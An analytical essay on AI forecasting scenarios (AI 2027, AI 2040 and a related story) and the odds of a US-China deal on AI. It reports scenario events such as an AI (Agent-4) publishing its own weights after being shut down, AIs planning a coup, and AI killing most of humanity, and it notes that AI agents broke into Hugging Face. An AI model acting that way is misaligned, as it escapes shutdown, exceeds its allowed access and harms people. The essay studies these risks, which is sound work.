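If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain uses its lead of a few months to go back to AI it can monitor, and succeeds in aligning it. Lifland stresses that the people in the story can't be confident the AI is aligned and have very little time to test it. Human diplomats consider a joint megaproject but don't settle on any plan. The treaty comes only in July 2028, after both countries have superintelligence, and the AIs work out its terms.

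In the second scenario, each side builds up its own strength before dealing with the other. After Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 and Washington shuts it down, Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to several dozen governments. NeuroMorph has already merged with Elaris, and the president uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to the merged company. The United States offers to share 15% of its AI compute among countries that let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4. It also offers its closest allies limited votes on the most important AI decisions.

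More than a dozen countries run Agent-4 anyway. In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The AIs on both sides then negotiate, and the governments sign a treaty before the end of the year.

In *AI 2040*, the governments themselves make the deal. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner's policy leads to a deal with China. Once each country can inspect the other's data centres, companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, partly because laboratories must publish their research. In the mid-2030s the governments halt AI development at about the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on alignment. The plan succeeds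 only if the deal lasts until that work is finished, around 2040.

| Ending | Date of the deal | Who works out the terms | What happens to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | 2029 | The AIs | AI kills almost everyone there, as elsewhere |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | July 2028 | The AIs | A coup that the AIs have planned topples its government |
| Second scenario | December 2027 | The AIs | Its government falls, and a US-led world government follows |
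| *AI 2040* | 2029 | The governments | Its government survives and its companies catch up |

In the three predicted endings, the US and China consolidate only after superhuman AIs have settled the terms. Governments reach a deal on their own only in the scenario that recommends one. The Chinese state does not survive any of the three predicted treaties. Two lead to American dominance, and the third leads to human extinction or something close to it. Officials in Beijing who read these scenarios would find little reason to accept a treaty designed by AIs.

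### The authors' odds and doubts

*AI 2040* sets out five policies that an American president might choose from. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare in August 2026.

| Plan | What Washington does | Does it need a deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or air strikes | No |
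| A | Slows down together with China, and each checks the other | Yes |
| S | Shuts down frontier development | Yes |

Kokotajlo had put the chance of Plan A at 15% and of Plan D at 30%. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he raised Plan A to 18% and lowered Plan D to 20%. He did not dispute these figures when an interviewer read them out. The revised figures leave 62% for other outcomes. Some of that presumably belongs to Plan S, so he must think the chance of a major deal of some kind is higher than 18%. Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%, according to 80,000 Hours.

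These numbers are judgements, not calculated from a model of how governments behave. A single accident moved one of them by ten points. They also include failed attempts at a deal, so the probability of a lasting merger is lower.

Lifland has estimated a 35% to 40% chance that a slowdown deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If the risk stayed the same every year, a deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting the decade that Plan A needs. Multiplying that by Kokotajlo's 18% gives a 7% chance that the two countries make a Plan A deal and keep it. This result combines two people's guesses, and a constant risk may be too pessimistic because Lifland expects better AI to produce technologies that would make the deal more stable.

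Past arms control agreements support his caution. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American and Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted little more than two years after it took effect. A deal on AI would have to survive at least two more American presidential elections, and each new president could abandon it.

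Even a deal that held might not prevent disaster. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would still carry a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Overall, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

Kokotajlo also has doubts about how the scenarios reach their deals. In the second scenario, a few months of great geopolitical upheaval end in a grand treaty, which he wrote felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him. He added that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

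His main regret about *AI 2040* is that almost nothing important happens in it before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would more realistically regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. This would be easier to start because the first step would not need Beijing's consent, and it would give the two governments a working system to copy. But an American president could stop after the first step, leaving domestic regulation and no merger.

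Some of the plans without a deal also include a failed attempt at one. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the story for Plan C, in which the president talks to China, but China insists on verifying American compliance for itself and Washington refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. The story evidently presents inspection as the point at which negotiations are most likely to break down.

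### What tabletop exercises can add

The AI Futures Project regularly runs tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs and decide turn by turn what each would do. Despite his doubts, Kokotajlo takes the second scenario's ending seriously because similar upheavals and treaties happen quite often in these exercises.

When a crisis in a game becomes frightening enough, intelligent people trying to act as governments sometimes look for a way out together, which is some evidence that a treaty is not absurd. However, David Abecassis of MIRI has watched games in which the US and China mostly sabotaged each other's AI and kept racing. Organisers write different rules and invite different players, so the games don't reliably show how often each outcome would occur.

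Players also differ from the leaders they represent. Most have probably thought about AI risk before the game, whereas a real president may not have. They don't have to persuade a parliament or face voters, and they don't risk their careers or countries by trusting the other side. A game also has to end by the evening, which may encourage players to settle. But players face no real consequences for starting a war, which could make games more violent than real life.

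Kokotajlo's favourite example suggests a better use for scenario forecasts. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their plan in war games. In one game, the officer playing the Americans kept his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The Japanese dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they won the battle in much the same way. The game couldn't show how likely an ambush was, but it did show what would happen if the Americans knew about the attack.

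In an equivalent game for a US-China deal, one team would try to cheat. Its attempts to hide chips or evade inspectors could show which parts of an agreement would fail first. Kokotajlo hopes policymakers will come to test plans for superintelligence in this adversarial way, as militaries test battle plans.

### Long chains and familiar stories

A scenario with many steps can be unlikely even when every step looks reasonable. If a deal depends on six conditions, and each has a 75% chance once the earlier ones have been met, the chance of all six is 0.75⁶, or 18%. That happens to be Kokotajlo's figure for Plan A. If each condition had a 60% chance, the chance of all six would be less than 5%, and at 90% it would be 53%. A forecaster who is slightly too confident at every step can therefore greatly overestimate the chance of the whole scenario.

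Lifland answers that any possible future, including the one that actually happens, will contain many unlikely details. The two countries could reach a deal without a particular whistleblower or drone attack, because other events could frighten the governments just as much. An estimate of the chance of a deal should therefore combine the chances of all the routes to one. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 27% chance that at least one works.

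This answer is correct but incomplete, because nearly every route shares some conditions. In all the treaty endings, AI becomes powerful enough to frighten both governments, each side can check what the other is doing (or thinks it can), and nobody wins outright before the treaty. Adding routes doesn't make those conditions more likely. Shared causes do help in one respect, because an accident that alarms Washington will probably alarm Beijing too, so both governments would tend to become more willing to negotiate at the same time.

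The second scenario is a small test of whether different courses of events lead to the same ending. Its author first tried an ending without a joint successor, then one in which the successor enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, and he was surprised by how closely his final version resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. He doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects something real or only a lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the joint successor from that scenario. A lack of imagination remains a reasonable explanation until forecasters who haven't read *AI 2027* arrive at the same ending.

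Vivid detail can also make an unlikely outcome seem likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked other forecasters for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Similarly, a treaty that follows a drone attack and a nuclear threat may seem more believable than a treaty on its own.

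The forecasters know that scenarios persuade people. Lifland says that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, and he credits much of the success of *AI 2027* to Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The *AI 2040* team moved the division of space among the AIs' owners out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange. People who read only the main text will therefore judge a future that looks more ordinary than the one the team has in mind.

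Detail helps people find mistakes in a scenario. A reader who doubts a scenario can point to the month that seems wrong, whereas a general claim about a future treaty gives them little to dispute. Several objections to Mutually Assured Compute Destruction were possible only because *AI 2040* specified where the data centres would be. Detail is therefore a good reason to examine a scenario closely, but not to think it more likely.

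Critics of *AI 2040* often treat it as a forecast, though its authors say it is not one. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists complaints that the scenario confuses prediction with aspiration and depends on events that will never happen. It replies to some of the objections that anyone who believes them should start working out an alternative. That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but even the best available plan may have little chance of happening. *Plan A by AI 2040*, which largely endorses the advice, describes the narrative as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The reviewer expects fairly competent governments to do something close to its broad outline, but this leaves open how likely governments are to be that competent.

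### The politics and the speed of progress

*AI 2027* has few characters on the Chinese side. A General Secretary who mistrusts software companies gives in to hawks in the Party, nationalises AI research, and has DeepCent lead the combined effort. American companies, officials, journalists and protesters disagree with one another throughout the story, while China mostly acts as a single actor. This makes a deal look simpler than it would be, because China's real ministries, armed forces and companies would have interests of their own.

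*AI 2040* explains more fully why China would agree. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese leaders in the story also fear that they will lose control of AI and that it will disrupt their society, and an enforced tie would suit them because they are losing the race. The last reason is the most convincing, because it requires no change in how Beijing sees AI. But it may not outweigh Beijing's dislike of inspection, and prominent Chinese advisers have publicly rejected a slowdown.

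*AI 2040* assumes that the United States makes good choices, but its account of American politics can be challenged too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the scenario's politicians see the world as the AI safety community does. Most real politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, the reader says, so they would not see a deal with China as the answer to public anger about AI. Taking over the AI companies would be a simpler campaign promise. The reader also doubts that a government that believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need a treaty would leave it in private hands.

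If Washington did nationalise its AI companies, a merger with China could become easier, because the president would no longer need the companies' agreement. It could also become harder, because a government that owned the leading AI would have more to lose by sharing it and might want to use it.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has a different complaint. Ngo worries that the scenarios talk so much about a race with China that they may strengthen the idea that the race can be won, when he thinks the likely result is that everyone loses control. Kokotajlo thinks Ngo may be right. The team used the language of racing because policymakers in Washington already did. The framing matters more than it would in most forecasts because *AI 2027* can help bring about the race it warns of, or the treaty it imagines, through its readers. 80,000 Hours reports that millions of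 people have read it, including Vice President Vance.

Much of the plot also depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from automating research to superintelligence within about a year. According to the second scenario, its course depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year it begins. If AI improved gradually over a decade, neither government would expect the other to become unbeatable within months, and the threats that drive both sides to negotiate would be weaker. The two governments would also lack an AI capable of designing a joint successor.

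In the August interview, Kevin Frazier raised research by Sayash Kapoor and others which found that AI was not yet good at coming up with new research ideas. Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* doesn't have AI doing this until mid-2027, so this weakness in mid-2026 proved little. Frazier had also noted that AI was already solving very hard mathematical problems, which makes a general lack of creativity a weaker objection to a fast takeoff than it was a year earlier. A fast takeoff could still fail for other reasons, such as a shortage of compute for experiments.

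Slower AI progress would reduce the chances of a treaty negotiated by AIs far more than those of one negotiated by governments. Diplomats and the engineers who build verification equipment need years, and in the predicted endings they run out of time. A slow takeoff would give them that time but remove much of their reason to hurry, so a deal between governments may be most likely at an intermediate speed.

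Plan A's economics have a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI will produce enough wealth to satisfy almost everyone, which would make a deal easier to sell. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, seriously doubts that an economy could grow by 50% in one year, as America's does in the scenario. If he is right, there would be less wealth to share, and both governments would find it harder to buy off companies and workers who lost from the deal.

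### The record by December 2026

Kokotajlo wrote a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and his record since then is one reason people take the later scenarios seriously. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls Kokotajlo's accuracy from 2021 to 2025 eerie. He also credits *AI 2027* with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026, and something like the American government's dispute with Anthropic over Fable. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. Several of the scenario's other claims about 2026 are specific enough to check.

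| *AI 2027*'s version of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | About 10%, on Epoch AI's October estimate |
| The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Chinese models are four to nine months behind |
| China makes or buys older chips and smuggles banned ones | It does all of these, and also rents chips abroad |
| Beijing starts to merge its AI companies, and almost half of China's compute works for one group | Dozens of Chinese companies still compete |
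| One American company leads, with the others three to nine months behind | Several American companies compete closely for the lead |
| AI assistants speed up the leading laboratory's research | AI writes huge amounts of code at OpenAI and Anthropic |

The scenario predicted the balance between the US and China well. Its figure for compute was only two percentage points too high, and its estimate of the gap between models falls inside the measured range. Some of this was easier to predict than it looks, because it meant extending trends already visible in April 2025. But many people at the time expected China either to fall far behind or to catch up completely, and neither has happened.

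AI 2027 was less accurate about how each country organises its AI. China has not nationalised its AI research or gathered its best researchers in a single zone, both of which the scenario forecast. In the United States, no company has a lead as large as that of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, so the second scenario gives OpenBrain two close competitors.

These wrong predictions matter more for a merger than the correct ones, because the treaty endings need someone on each side who can hand over or replace a whole country's AI. Both countries are further from having such a person than the scenario expected. *AI 2040* also requires the American and Chinese governments to bind many companies at once, but it does assume that there will be many.

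Diplomacy has started earlier than in *AI 2040*, where little of importance happens between the two governments before 2029. In 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies petitioned for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging because the companies had previously planned on something close to Plan D. But the US has also tightened its chip controls, and neither Trump nor Xi has proposed a joint slowdown.

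Kokotajlo's estimate of when AI will reach the turning point in *AI 2027* has moved back and forth. When the team started writing the scenario, he thought there was an even chance of this happening by 2027. His estimate was 2028 by the time of publication, slipped to 2030 towards the end of 2025, and had returned to about 2028 by August 2026. He told Lawfare that the turning point would probably come by 2030 but probably not by the end of 2027.

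The predicted events that bear directly on consolidation are not yet due. *AI 2027* puts the theft of the leading American model in February 2027 and the treaty in 2028 or 2029, depending on the ending. If those dates pass without either event, critics can fairly fault the timetable, but the authors can say the events are only delayed. They already say that the second scenario could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035. A better early test would be whether governments start taking the steps the scenario requires before any treaty, such as taking control of their own companies' compute or letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.
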